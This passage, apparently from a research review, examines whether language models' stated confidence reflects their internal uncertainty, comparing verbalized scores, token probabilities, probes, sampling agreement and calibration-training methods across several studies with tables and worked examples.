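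Some evidence counts against this view. The phrase and numerical ratings both came from requests to judge an existing answer, but that didn't guarantee agreement. Their correlations with each other ranged from 0.03 to 0.51. For Gemma 3 on MMLU-Pro, the phrase ratings predicted abstention with an AUROC of 0.72, while the numerical ratings had an AUROC of 0.46, slightly below chance. The different prompt for token confidence may also matter little, since Kim and Kang found that context had little effect on their comparison when the model chose from listed options.

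P(True) would be a useful control because it is the probability the model assigns to the token "True" when judging a displayed answer. If P(True) also predicted abstention much better than correctness, the gap would come from reviewing an answer rather than from putting confidence into words.

### Reasoning models

Kumaran repeated the test on Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2, GPT-oss-120B and Qwen3-235B with its reasoning switched on, and added two harder question sets to the original two. One of the new sets was Humanity's Last Exam, which requires free-text answers. The gap for phrase ratings was positive in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and question set, with a median of 0.16. GPT-oss's ratings on MMLU-Pro had one of the strongest links with behaviour, predicting abstention with an AUROC of 0.96 and correctness with an AUROC of 0.77.

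Another analysis measured how much of the variation in ratings each outcome explained after controlling for the other. The main text reports that the later decision had the larger effect in 14 of 16 combinations, with a median effect size of 0.25. The detailed table supports only 13 combinations and a median of 0.14, which weakens the result but doesn't overturn it.

The residual analysis is harder to interpret for reasoning models. After Kumaran removed correctness and token confidence from the ratings, the ratings retained a median of 87% of their power to predict abstention. But token confidence is a poor measure of a reasoning model's evidence, because the model often gives one option nearly all the probability by the end of a long chain of reasoning, so removing token confidence takes little out of the ratings. The rating and abstention prompts also included the model's full reasoning,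 so doubts in that text could both lower the rating and encourage abstention.

### The decision in the activations

Kumaran examined the link more directly by training two probes on Gemma 4's activations, one to predict whether the model would later abstain and the other whether its answer was right. On SimpleQA, with activations from just after the displayed answer and before any mention of abstaining, the abstention probe reached an AUROC of 0.94, compared with about 0.82 for the three confidence scores combined. The correctness probe reached only 0.66. With activations from the end of the question, before the options and answer, the AUROC was 0.68 for abstention and 0.53 for correctness. Gemma 3 showed the same pattern.

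So by the time Gemma 4 has read its answer, most of what determines its later decision is already present. Kumaran also argues that the model's state is organized more around commitment than truth, but the difference between 0.94 and 0.66 is weak evidence for this. The model's decision depends on its own activations, while correctness depends on facts it may not know. Token confidence also had an AUROC of 0.66 for correctness, so there may have been little more information about correctness for a probe to find. The near-right angle between the two probes' weights adds little support, for the same reasons as in Miao and Ungar's study.

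The phrase rating predicted correctness less well than the probe, with an AUROC of 0.53. Gemma 4 therefore had some information about correctness that its rating didn't convey, as the readout view predicts. Both views can be partly right about the same model, because it may judge its answer separately and also leave useful evidence out of that judgement.

Kumaran then steered the abstention decision with two vectors, one derived from answers with high and low ratings and the other from answers with high and low token confidence. Each was adjusted to remove the direction of the other. Steering Gemma 4 towards low confidence with the rating vector made it abstain more often. Steering it towards high confidence had a smaller effect, perhaps because it abstained on only 15% of questions without steering. The token-confidence vector also changed how often it abstained, so both kinds of confidence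 seem to affect the decision. Kumaran compared these results with unsteered answers. A random vector of the same size would have been a useful control, since random vectors produced some of the improvement in the experiments by Ji and colleagues.

### Answer quality and readiness to commit

Kumaran and colleagues describe stated confidence as an evaluation of answer quality, and Kumaran's later paper describes it as readiness to commit. The two descriptions are largely compatible. Suppose a model estimates the probability $\hat p$ that its answer is right and commits whenever $\hat p$ is above a threshold. Its evaluation of the answer then determines its readiness to commit. A rating equal to $\hat p$ would predict the decision perfectly, but it would predict correctness only as well as the model's knowledge allowed. For example, a model that assigned a high probability to Sydney being the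 capital of Australia would give that answer a high rating, commit to it and be wrong.

A decision–truth gap can therefore arise even when a score reflects the model's actual estimate of correctness, if that estimate is poorly informed. This conflicts with Kumaran's starting assumption that a score which tracks correctness should predict abstention only as far as it predicts correctness. Kumaran accepts, though, that an inaccurate estimate can still count as confidence. The results are strong evidence that ratings are related to what the model will do, but they don't rule out that the ratings and the behaviour both follow from the model's mistaken beliefs about which answers are right.

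The two descriptions have different implications when the penalty for a wrong answer changes. Ghosh and colleagues' scoring rule deducted 2 points for a wrong answer, so answering was worthwhile only if $\hat p$ was above two thirds. A 10-point penalty would raise that threshold to 10/11, or about 0.91. The model should then become less ready to commit, but its estimate of the answer's quality shouldn't change. Researchers could state the penalty before asking for the rating and see whether the rating changes.

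The published data show only that decisions respond to such pressure. Removing the warning from the abstention prompt cut GPT-4o's abstention rate on SimpleQA from 72% to 35%. Kumaran collected the confidence ratings without mentioning abstention or penalties, so they don't show whether a penalty would change the ratings too. If ratings stayed the same when the penalty rose, "readiness to commit" would explain little that an imperfect estimate doesn't. If they fell, a rating of 90 would partly reflect the penalty for being wrong, and users couldn't read it as a probability even when the model's beliefs were accurate.

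## Whether token probability is a sound standard for internal uncertainty

Kumaran's analysis uses token confidence to represent the model's evidence that its answer is right. Researchers who call stated confidence unfaithful because it differs from token probabilities make a similar assumption. Whether this assumption is reasonable depends on what "internal uncertainty" means, and people use the term in at least three ways.

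### Three meanings of internal uncertainty

Internal uncertainty can mean how widely a model spreads its probability over strings, the exact texts it might write. It can also mean how widely the model spreads probability over meanings, which semantic entropy measures by adding together the probabilities of all the wordings of each answer. Or it can mean an estimate, represented somewhere in the network, of how likely the answer is to be correct. Researchers can measure both kinds of spread by sampling the model's outputs. The estimate is hypothetical, and a model might not have one.

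Suppose a model answers "Who wrote *Middlemarch*?" with "George Eliot" (probability 0.40), "Mary Ann Evans" (0.25), "Eliot" (0.20), "Marian Evans" (0.10) or "Jane Austen" (0.05). The first four refer to the same person, so the right answer has a total probability of 0.95. The entropy is 1.42 nats over strings but only 0.20 nats over meanings. If the model wrote "George Eliot" and stated a confidence of 95%, it would look badly overconfident next to a token confidence of 0.40, even though 95% matches the total probability of the right answer.

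Suppose the model answers, with a probability of 0.95, that the world's largest desert is the Sahara, when it is actually Antarctica. Its internal estimate that this answer is correct might also be 0.95, in which case it is simply mistaken. But the estimate might be 0.30 if the network represents that the popular answer to this question is often wrong. The output probabilities are the same in both cases, so sampling more answers wouldn't distinguish them.

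| Invented case | Likeliest string | Likeliest meaning | Estimate of being correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author of *Middlemarch* | 0.40 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Largest desert, model mistaken | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Largest desert, model doubtful | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.30 |
| Any prime number below 208 | 0.02 | 0.02 | Nearly 1 |

The last row uses the request from Lin and colleagues, which 46 primes satisfy. A model that chose evenly among them would give each a probability of about 0.02, even if it was sure that every one was correct.

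Pawitan and Holmes doubt that models have a single estimate of how likely they are to be correct. They conclude that the models they tested lack "any internally coherent sense of confidence", partly because small changes in a prompt had large effects. On the questions about causation, Mistral Large 2 kept 13% of its answers when they told it to think again carefully, but 98% when they first asked for its confidence and then described double-checking as routine. When they asked GPT-4o for fair betting odds, it gave 1:1 on 55% of the questions, which implies a 50% chance of being right, although its accuracy was 67%. These results from 2024 models don't rule out a stable estimate, since a person can also back down from an answer under pressure without becoming less sure of it.

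### Chance events and questions with many right answers

Toney-Wails and Wails (2025), in *Certain but not Probable?*, gave GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-Chat ten requests such as flipping a coin or picking a Shakespeare play, and told them to reply only with the result. They sampled five replies to each request. Every reply was a valid outcome, but its average token probability was usually far from what an even choice would give:

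| Request | Even choice | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip a coin | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Roll a six-sided die | 0.17 | 0.96 | 0.30 |
| Pick a Shakespeare play | 0.03 | 0.66 | 0.98 |
| Pick a bingo ball | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.87 |

Adding words such as "fair" or "uniformly at random" brought some probabilities closer to an even choice but moved others further from it. For example, DeepSeek-Chat's probability for its chosen playing card rose from 0.6 to 0.994.

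Both models could describe the correct probabilities in conversation. GPT-4.1 gave "heads" a probability of nearly 1 even though it could explain that a fair coin lands heads half the time. The token probability reflects how settled the model's choice of reply was, not how likely the coin is to land heads. In the bingo result, by contrast, a probability of 0.09 looks like serious doubt, but there was no reason to doubt that the reply was valid.

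Toney-Wails and Wails treat the mismatch as a failure, and it is one if a user wants random numbers. A comparison of confidence scores needs to treat questions like these separately. The same applies to the question about a friend from kindergarten, because GPT-4's high token probability and low stated confidence were both sensible there.

DeepSeek-Chat rolled a 4 in all five samples, which would happen less than 1% of the time if the probability of a 4 were about 0.3. The probabilities a provider reports may differ from those its software samples from, so researchers should check this before treating the reported probabilities as a standard.

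### What post-training does to the spread

Token probabilities are easiest to defend in base models. Suppose an answer is right 60% of the time on questions of a certain kind. If the model gives it probability $p$ and the only alternative $1-p$, the average pre-training loss is

$$-0.6\log p-0.4\log(1-p)$$

This is lowest at $p=0.6$, so pre-training rewards a probability that matches the answer's accuracy.

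Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) extend this argument from tokens to meanings in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. They measured a model's confidence by the agreement among its sampled answers. This confidence matched accuracy well on four sets of questions in base models that answered with a word or a sentence.

Nakkiran and colleagues' explanation is that a base model with 70% confidence and 60% accuracy could reduce its loss by lowering the probability of every wording of its most likely answer. To do this, the model must be able to predict, before it writes the first word, which answer it is likely to give, but it doesn't need to determine whether that answer is right. They prove one step of this argument and support the others with weaker results and experiments. As they predicted, calibration was unreliable in instruction-tuned models and in base models that reasoned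 before answering.

Reinforcement learning pushes the probabilities somewhere else. Suppose the model's favourite answer is right 60% of the time, its alternative is right the other 40%, and only right answers earn a reward of 1. If the model gives its favourite with probability $p$, the expected reward is

$$0.6p+0.4(1-p)=0.4+0.2p$$

If an answer has a 0.6 chance of being right, training that rewards only correct answers still pushes the model's probability $p$ of giving it towards 1, because the expected reward is highest at $p=1$. Many training methods limit this effect by penalizing large departures from the original model. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) cites studies in which well-calibrated models became overconfident after this kind of training. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong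 answer, so a model often gains nothing by admitting ignorance.

*Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) measures the spread of a model's token probabilities with a "branching factor", roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among at each step. Post-training typically cut this factor by two to five times, and at the start of a reply it could fall from 12 to 1.2. A factor of 1.2 corresponds to a choice between two tokens with probabilities of about 0.955 and 0.045. *LLM Probability Concentration* (2025) attributes much of the narrowing to stylistic stock words such as "Sure", which steer the model towards a narrower range of replies. A smaller branching factor therefore doesn't show by itself that a model has become more confident in its answers.

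Better evidence comes from Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*. They tested base and instruction-tuned versions of six Llama, Qwen and Gemma models on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. They ran the instruction-tuned versions both with and without the chat template, the formatting that marks who is speaking. Averaging their published ECE values gives:

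| Version | Option probabilities | P(True) | Stated percentage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.39 |
| Instruction-tuned, no chat template | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.55 |
| Instruction-tuned, chat template | 0.22 | 0.29 | 0.61 |

Post-training made all three scores worse, even though accuracy rose by 3.7 percentage points. The table can't show which score is best, because the researchers scored all four options rather than only the chosen one. Option probabilities must add up to 1, whereas a model that rates each option separately can give all four 90% confidence.

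Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also found that P(True) averaged 0.16 higher when they presented an answer as the model's own than when they presented the same answer as the user's. P(True) is a token probability too, so a score can be biased even when it is read from the network's output.

Post-training can also make the spread of a model's answers depend more on the question's wording. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2, an older model, and found that rewording accounted for a larger share of the variation in the chat model's answers than in the base model's. Sampling many answers to one wording could therefore make the chat model look more certain than sampling across equivalent wordings would.

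### The final token after a long chain of reasoning

When a model reasons before it answers, the probability of an answer $a$ to a question $x$ is an average over all the reasoning $r$ it might have written:

$$p(a\mid x)=\sum_r p(r\mid x)\,p(a\mid x,r)$$

Suppose 60% of the possible chains of reasoning lead to answer A and 40% to answer B, and each ends with a probability of 0.99 for its own conclusion. The overall probability of A is 0.6 × 0.99 + 0.4 × 0.01, or about 0.60. But the final token has a probability of 0.99 whichever chain the model writes, because that probability is calculated after the reasoning has reached a conclusion. It no longer reflects how likely the model was to reach the other answer.

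To measure token confidence in reasoning models on SimpleQA and MMLU-Pro, Kumaran cut the reasoning off at 95% of its length and asked the model for its current answer. This was too early for SuperGPQA-hard, a set of graduate-level questions, because Gemini 3 Flash often hadn't chosen an option by then. Its token confidence was close to chance at predicting correctness (AUROC 0.52). Measuring after the reasoning had finished raised the AUROC to 0.58, but the probabilities were much more saturated. For the free-text answers to Humanity's Last Exam, he used the log-probability of the answer.

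These are the AUROC values for correctness in the seven combinations where token probabilities were available:

| Model | Questions | Token confidence | Verbalized confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | SimpleQA | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | MMLU-Pro | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | SuperGPQA-hard | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Humanity's Last Exam | 0.55 | 0.62 |
| Qwen3-235B | SimpleQA | 0.56 | 0.54 |
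| Qwen3-235B | MMLU-Pro | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| Qwen3-235B | SuperGPQA-hard | 0.56 | 0.64 |

Verbalized confidence did better than token confidence in four of the seven comparisons. Each set had only 500 to 1,000 questions, so several of these differences could be due to chance, and two models aren't enough to show that verbalized confidence is generally better. But the results remove the usual reason for treating token confidence as the standard in reasoning models.

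Qwen3-235B was also tested on two of these benchmarks with its reasoning switched off. With reasoning on, the AUROC of token confidence fell from 0.73 to 0.56 on SimpleQA and from 0.71 to 0.54 on MMLU-Pro, while that of verbalized confidence was about the same on SimpleQA and slightly higher on MMLU-Pro. The comparison is loose because the answers also changed, and Kumaran read the token probabilities at a different point. Still, we'd expect this result if the reasoning had resolved most of the uncertainty before the final answer.

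### Reading doubt from the reasoning

If the doubt appears in the reasoning, another model should be able to find it there. Podolak and Verma (2025), in *Read Your Own Mind*, tested this with a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 on 270 questions, mostly about facts or mathematics. They controlled how long the model reasoned by cutting it off at a limit or adding "Wait" if it tried to stop early. Its stated confidence improved a lot with even a little reasoning:

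| Score (AUROC for correctness) | All questions | Facts | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, no reasoning | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| Stated confidence, about 220 tokens in total | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.73 |
| Semantic entropy, ten answers without reasoning | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

On the factual questions, accuracy rose only from 51% to 53%, so the model became much better at recognizing its errors but made only slightly fewer of them. The comparison with semantic entropy is less exact because that score applied to the most common of ten sampled answers, which often differed from the answer the model gave after reasoning.

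Podolak and Verma then gave DeepSeek's reasoning to GPT-4o-mini, which listed the possible answers and predicted which one DeepSeek would give. They used the entropy of this prediction as an uncertainty score. With about 3,400 tokens of reasoning, this score had an AUROC of 0.841 for detecting wrong answers, compared with 0.851 for DeepSeek's stated confidence. The Spearman correlation between the two scores had an absolute value of 0.57.

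The researchers conclude that DeepSeek has no uncertainty it can access directly, and that its stated confidence summarizes the alternatives it considered while reasoning. The experiment only partly supports this. DeepSeek was instructed to keep reassessing its confidence as it reasoned, and a sample of its reasoning includes the remark "I'm pretty confident about that." The reader may simply have relied on such remarks.

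The list of possible answers may also have given the reader an unfair advantage. The prompt for the list asked for it to include both the correct answer and DeepSeek's final answer, which were different options only when DeepSeek was wrong. The extra option could raise the reader's entropy for wrong answers and so improve its AUROC.

The two scores can have similar AUROCs without containing the same information. With a correlation of 0.57, they share about a third of the variance in their ranks. Semantic entropy worked well on answers without reasoning, so the model's output distribution already contained useful information about its likely errors. The model may have been unable to report that information in a single step.

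Even so, the reader experiment supports looking for a reasoning model's uncertainty in its written reasoning. It doesn't measure how much better this works than using token confidence, which Podolak and Verma didn't test.

### The case for token confidence without reasoning

Token confidence has performed much better when models answer multiple-choice questions without reasoning. In Kumaran's tests of four such models, it predicted correctness better than both phrase and numerical ratings in all eight combinations of model and question set. Its average AUROC was 0.71, compared with 0.59 for phrases and 0.57 for numbers.

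These models' raw probabilities were far too high, but this was fairly easy to correct. Kumaran divided the logits $\ell$ by a temperature $T$, chosen on separate questions, before applying the softmax:

$$c=\text{softmax}(\ell/T)_{\hat y}$$

where $\hat y$ is the chosen option. The best temperatures were between 3.4 and 7.8. With two options and a temperature of 5, a probability of 0.99 becomes 0.71. After this correction, the ECE was between 0.02 and 0.07. With two options, the correction leaves the order of the questions unchanged, and with more options it usually changes it only a little. Post-training had therefore left useful information in the order of the token scores, even though their values were badly inflated.

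Multiple choice also avoids the problem of wording. Each answer has only one label, so the distribution of probability over strings is almost the same as the distribution over meanings. In free text, token probability has a smaller and less dependable advantage. The advantage was slight for Gemma 3 on trivia questions, and in Kim and Kang's tests the text before the answer could reverse it.

Token confidence can predict correctness well without measuring the model's own estimate of whether it is correct. If that estimate predicted correctness less well than the token probabilities do, even a faithful report of it would have a lower AUROC than token confidence. A gap between stated confidence and token confidence therefore isn't enough to show that the stated confidence is unfaithful.

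### Which score suits which meaning

| Meaning of internal uncertainty | Token confidence | Verbalized confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Spread over strings | Direct measure, if it is the raw probability of the whole answer | Not suitable |
| Spread over meanings | Suitable if each answer has one wording and the model doesn't reason first | Not a dependable substitute for sampling |
| Estimate of being correct | Reasonable proxy for multiple choice without reasoning, after rescaling | Weak proxy, but competitive in reasoning models |

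For free-text answers, measuring how a model's probability is spread over different meanings normally requires sampling. Stated confidence is a poor replacement because, as *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) found, it can differ between replies that give the same answer. The entries for the model's estimate of being correct are more tentative. Researchers have no agreed way to measure that estimate, so they have mostly tested the scores against the right answers.

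Zhang and colleagues found an average correlation of only 0.135 between stated confidence and token probability on classification tasks. Probability split between different wordings of the same answer can't explain this, because the tasks had fixed labels and the token score compared only the probabilities of those labels. The score was therefore a reasonable measure of how the model spread its probability over the possible answers. But token probabilities alone can't rule out that stated confidence followed a separate estimate of being correct.

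## Whether aligning or combining the scores makes them more reliable

The best remedy may depend on why the correlation is weak. If a model has useful internal information but doesn't report it, training it to do so should help. If token confidence and stated confidence contain different information, training the model to make one match the other would lose some of that information, and combining the two scores should work better. Researchers have tried both approaches, but they have rarely measured both accuracy and the agreement between the scores in the same experiment.

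### Training stated confidence to match token confidence

Direct Confidence Alignment trains a model to state its own token confidence. Zhang, Mayowa and colleagues had models answer multiple-choice questions and state how sure they were, then copied each reply and replaced the stated number with the token confidence. If a model wrote "B, 95%" but gave B a probability of 0.62, the copy read "B, 62%". The researchers trained each model on 9,348 pairs of original and edited replies with direct preference optimization, which makes the preferred text in a pair more probable relative to the other. The preferred text was always the edited copy, whether or not the answer was right.

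These are the averages over four question sets, with the gap between the scores in percentage points:

| Model | Spearman, before | Spearman, after | Gap, before | Gap, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.34 | 0.42 | 9.9 | 5.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.28 | 0.23 | 38.7 | 44.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.19 | 0.13 | 23.0 | 48.9 |

The method worked only for Gemma. Its correlation also rose on the two question sets left out of training, from 0.32 to 0.39 on OpenBookQA and from 0.41 to 0.51 on TruthfulQA. But Gemma's scores were already clustered near the top of the scale, and the researchers acknowledge that training may have pushed them higher.

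Llama may have failed because training also changed the token confidence it was meant to match. After training, it mostly stated confidence below 50%, near its original token confidence, but its token confidence had risen to mostly above 50%. Mistral stated 40% to 50% on most questions while its token confidence rose, so its stated confidence moved away from both its original and its new token confidence. One possible reason is that a preference pair only teaches the model that, for example, 62 is better than 95, so the model can learn to avoid high numbers without learning which number fits which question.

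The paper reports no ECE or AUROC against correct answers, so it doesn't show whether stated confidence became more reliable, even for Gemma. After training, Gemma answered 61% of the TruthfulQA questions correctly. If its stated confidence averaged 90% or more, its ECE was at least 0.29, no matter how closely the two scores agreed.

### How agreement can rise while errors remain

A small invented example shows the problem. A model gives two right answers and two wrong ones, and training makes it state its token confidence exactly:

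| Answer | Correct | Token confidence | Stated before training | Stated after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 2 | Yes | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| 3 | No | 0.97 | 0.60 | 0.97 |
| 4 | No | 0.94 | 0.70 | 0.94 |

Training raises the Spearman correlation between the two scores from 0.2 to 1 and reduces the average gap from 0.20 to zero. But the same two answers are still wrong, so only half are right, while average stated confidence rises from 0.75 to 0.95. The AUROC of stated confidence falls from 1, where every right answer ranks above every wrong one, to 0.5, which is no better than chance.

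Copying an internal score works better if that score at least ranks the answers well. Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, trained GPT-4.1-mini on targets based on agreement among its sampled answers. One version used the agreement score itself as the target. The other used the model's accuracy at each level of agreement, so if answers with full agreement were right 70% of the time, their target was 0.70.

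| Question set | Measure | Untrained | Raw agreement as target | Corrected target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | ECE | 0.61 | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| MMLU-Pro | AUROC | 0.52 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| GSM8K | ECE | 0.75 | 0.37 | 0.04 |
| GSM8K | AUROC | 0.53 | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| TriviaQA | ECE | 0.41 | 0.23 | 0.08 |
| TriviaQA | AUROC | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.83 |

Both targets improved AUROC by about the same amount, but raw agreement left a large calibration error because the agreement scores were overconfident. The internal score was useful for ranking answers, but the answer key was needed to determine how high the confidence scores should be.

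The gains were smaller on new subjects. After training on all three question sets with the corrected target, AUROC rose by about 0.05 on medical, legal and TruthfulQA questions. ECE fell on the medical and legal questions but rose from 0.10 to 0.18 on TruthfulQA. The same level of agreement can correspond to different accuracy in different subjects, so a correction learned on one may not work for another.

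Steyvers and colleagues also tested whether training a model on one way of expressing confidence improved another. Models trained to state their confidence as a number became no better at choosing which of two questions they were more likely to answer correctly, and training on that choice did not improve the stated confidence. This counts against the idea that training simply gives the model access to one internal uncertainty score. Models trained on both tasks did better on new subjects than models trained only to state a number, with an AUROC of 0.79 instead of 0.75 on the medical questions.

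### Training on correct answers

Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, trained stated confidence directly on whether each answer was right. The model answers a question and then produces a probability $q_i$ for each possible confidence score $i$ from 0 to 100. With $y=1$ for a right answer and $y=0$ for a wrong one, the training loss is

$$\ell=\sum_{i=0}^{100}q_i\Big(y-\frac{i}{100}\Big)^2$$

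Suppose the model is right on 70% of questions of a certain kind. Always writing 95 gives an average loss of 0.7 × 0.05² + 0.3 × 0.95², or about 0.27, while always writing 70 gives 0.21. The loss is lowest when the model writes the number closest to its real chance of being right.

The researchers trained three models on HotpotQA, a set of questions that usually need several steps of reasoning, and found that 2,000 examples were enough. The averages printed in the paper include HotpotQA. These cover only the four question sets left out of training:

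| Model | ECE, before | ECE, after | AUROC, before | AUROC, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.23 | 0.13 | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.65 |

Both measures improved in all 12 combinations of model and held-out question set, although a few of the improvements were tiny. But the result depends on the training questions. When Li and colleagues trained Llama on the mathematics problems in GSM8K instead, its AUROC on HotpotQA was 0.66, below the untrained model's 0.69. The loss function also doesn't guarantee good calibration in practice. Qwen still had an ECE of 0.42 on HotpotQA, even though it was trained on that set.

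Another experiment shows how much of the improvement came from information the model already had. The researchers left Llama's network unchanged and trained only a new output layer to estimate confidence from the network's final activations. On the held-out sets, this layer had an average AUROC of 0.64, compared with 0.57 for the untrained model and 0.66 for the fully trained one. The new layer alone therefore achieved about three quarters of the improvement, which fits the view that models contain usable information that their confidence scores don't reflect.

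But stated confidence can improve without better access to internal information. Li and colleagues also trained Llama to rate answers written by GPT-4o. Llama's ratings predicted which of those answers were right slightly better than GPT-4o's own ratings did, with an average AUROC of 0.60 against 0.57 on the held-out sets, though most of the difference came from one set. Llama has no access to GPT-4o's activations, so it must have rated the answers without using GPT-4o's internal information. The study doesn't report the correlation between stated and token confidence before and after training, which would help show whether training brought the two closer.

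### A failed distillation and its rescue

In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (April 2026), Cacioli tried to teach Gemma 3 4B to state, in a single reply, a confidence that reflects how many of ten sampled answers would be correct. For each of 2,000 trivia questions, he counted the correct answers among the ten and converted the count into a target confidence, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten.

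This target already includes the answer key, as ConfTuner's does, so it isn't pure agreement, despite the paper's title. If Gemma gave the same wrong answer ten times, its agreement would be 100% but its target would be 5%.

Cacioli preregistered the method, committing to the procedure and the rules for judging it before he collected results. Under this plan, he kept only questions whose most common answer was right, so that the model wouldn't learn wrong answers. This removed 893 questions, including nearly all those with low targets. The model learned to state high confidence on almost every question. The AUROC of its stated confidence fell from 0.554 to 0.509 and its accuracy fell from 57.2% to 49.6%, and the preregistered rules required him to stop.

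He then trained again on all 2,000 questions, a change he labels exploratory. The AUROC on held-out trivia questions rose to 0.774. A control model trained on the same answers with shuffled confidence targets had an AUROC of 0.501, so the improvement came from matching targets to questions, not from learning a format.

The rescued model's confidence scores were rarely moderate. They were 5% for 494 of the 1,000 test questions and 95% for 498. Accuracy was 22.3% in the first group and 77.1% in the second, which implies an ECE of about 0.18. That is much better than before training, when nearly all the scores were close to the maximum and just over half the answers were right, but a score of 95% still overstated accuracy by about 18 points. Overall accuracy also stayed 7.5 points below its original level.

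The new stated confidence predicted correctness better than the entropy of the answer's first token (AUROC 0.701) but worse than the study's main probe (0.805). Cacioli also compares it with the ten-sample score (0.999) and concludes that about 22.5% of the available discrimination was lost. The ten-sample score isn't a fair ceiling for a confidence score, because it counts *correct* samples and so can't be calculated without already knowing the answer.

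On MMLU, which wasn't in the training data, AUROC rose from 0.535 to 0.616. Measured accuracy rose from 54.2% to 77.4%, which is hard to believe because the training used 2,000 trivia questions and lowered trivia accuracy. The increase may come from how the answers were read, since the models formatted their answers differently after training and Cacioli used a separate program to read each format. The control can't rule this out because only 66 of its 498 replies were readable. The MMLU result is weak evidence of transfer until someone repeats the test with a common answer format.

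### Weighting the digits of a stated score

Combining scores avoids retraining the model. The cheapest version uses the probabilities of the digits in the stated number. For a two-digit score, *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* calculates

$$c=\sum_{d=0}^{9}10d\,P(\text{tens}=d)+\sum_{d=0}^{9}d\,P(\text{units}=d)$$

If the tens digit is 9 with probability 0.7 and 8 with probability 0.3, and the units digit is 5 with probability 0.9 and 0 with probability 0.1, the score is 87 + 4.5 = 91.5. The formula treats the digits as independent, which is an approximation.

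The results for Qwen3-32B, averaged over four classification tasks, include the area under the accuracy–rejection curve. This is the average accuracy of the remaining answers as a developer rejects more and more of the least confident ones.

| Score | AUROC | ECE | Area under accuracy–rejection curve | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number as written | 0.661 | 0.235 | 0.713 | 1.7 |
| Number with weighted digits | 0.670 | 0.234 | 0.736 | 1.7 |
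| Probability of the answer label | 0.623 | 0.283 | 0.723 | 1.0 |
| Average of four written numbers | 0.678 | 0.238 | 0.734 | 6.8 |

Weighting the digits barely changed AUROC or ECE. The larger gain in the last measure comes at least partly from the finer scale, because the paper calculates the curve in steps, which penalizes a score with few possible thresholds. A finer scale adds little new information about which answers are right. The method also doesn't use the probability of the answer itself, so it doesn't test whether combining the two kinds of confidence score helps.

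### Joining stated confidence with sampling agreement

A stronger test of combination comes from Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*. They asked three reasoning models questions from 17 tasks, sampled several replies to each, and gave equal weight to sampling agreement and to the average confidence stated in the replies that gave the most common answer. The table gives AUROC in percentage points:

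| Subject | Samples | Stated confidence | Agreement | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 2 | 73.4 | 70.6 | 84.2 |
| Mathematics | 8 | 81.4 | 79.4 | 88.4 |
| Other sciences | 2 | 75.8 | 66.6 | 80.2 |
| Other sciences | 8 | 78.3 | 75.5 | 82.0 |
| Humanities | 2 | 70.4 | 63.3 | 74.9 |
| Humanities | 8 | 72.6 | 71.3 | 77.0 |

The combined score from two samples beat either score alone from eight samples. The paper's headline gain of 12.9 points in mathematics compares the combined score from two samples with a score from only one. When both use two samples, the gain over stated confidence is 10.8 points in mathematics and about 4.5 in the other subjects.

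Most of the extra gain in mathematics comes from AIME, a set of only 60 competition problems, where the combined score was 22.3 points better than stated confidence. On the two larger mathematics sets, the gains were 4.4 and 5.8 points, similar to those in other subjects.

With two samples, the combined score beat the better single score on all 17 tasks, by 3 to 7 points. The researchers used equal weights throughout rather than fitting them to each task. Changing the weights made little difference as long as both scores counted. This is because agreement between two samples can only be 1 or 0.5. With equal weights, disagreement lowers the combined score by 0.25, while a fall in stated confidence from 95 to 75 lowers it by only 0.10. The combined score therefore mostly ranks questions where the replies agree above those where they disagree, then uses stated confidence to order the questions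 within each group.

Del and colleagues also found the largest gains where the two scores were least correlated, as the formula for two predictors would suggest. But with two samples, a low correlation is partly due to the coarse agreement score, and stated confidence helps by breaking ties.

This study doesn't report calibration or include token confidence. The evidence for combining token confidence with stated confidence is weaker. In Kumaran's tests without written reasoning, stated confidence usually added little to token confidence as a predictor of correctness. Combining scores looks more useful when developers have several samples, or when a reasoning model's token confidence is too saturated to predict correctness well by itself.

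### Confidence-weighted voting

Stated confidence can also help choose an answer. Zhang and colleagues sampled 16 replies per question from GPT-4.1-nano on their eight classification tasks and added up the confidence scores for each answer. If nine replies gave answer A with a score of 6 each and seven gave answer B with a score of 9 each, A would win a simple vote, but B would win the weighted vote by 63 to 54.

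| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One vote per reply | 0.731 |
| Three confidence levels, with weights of 1 to 3 | 0.753 |
| Scores from 0 to 10 | 0.783 |

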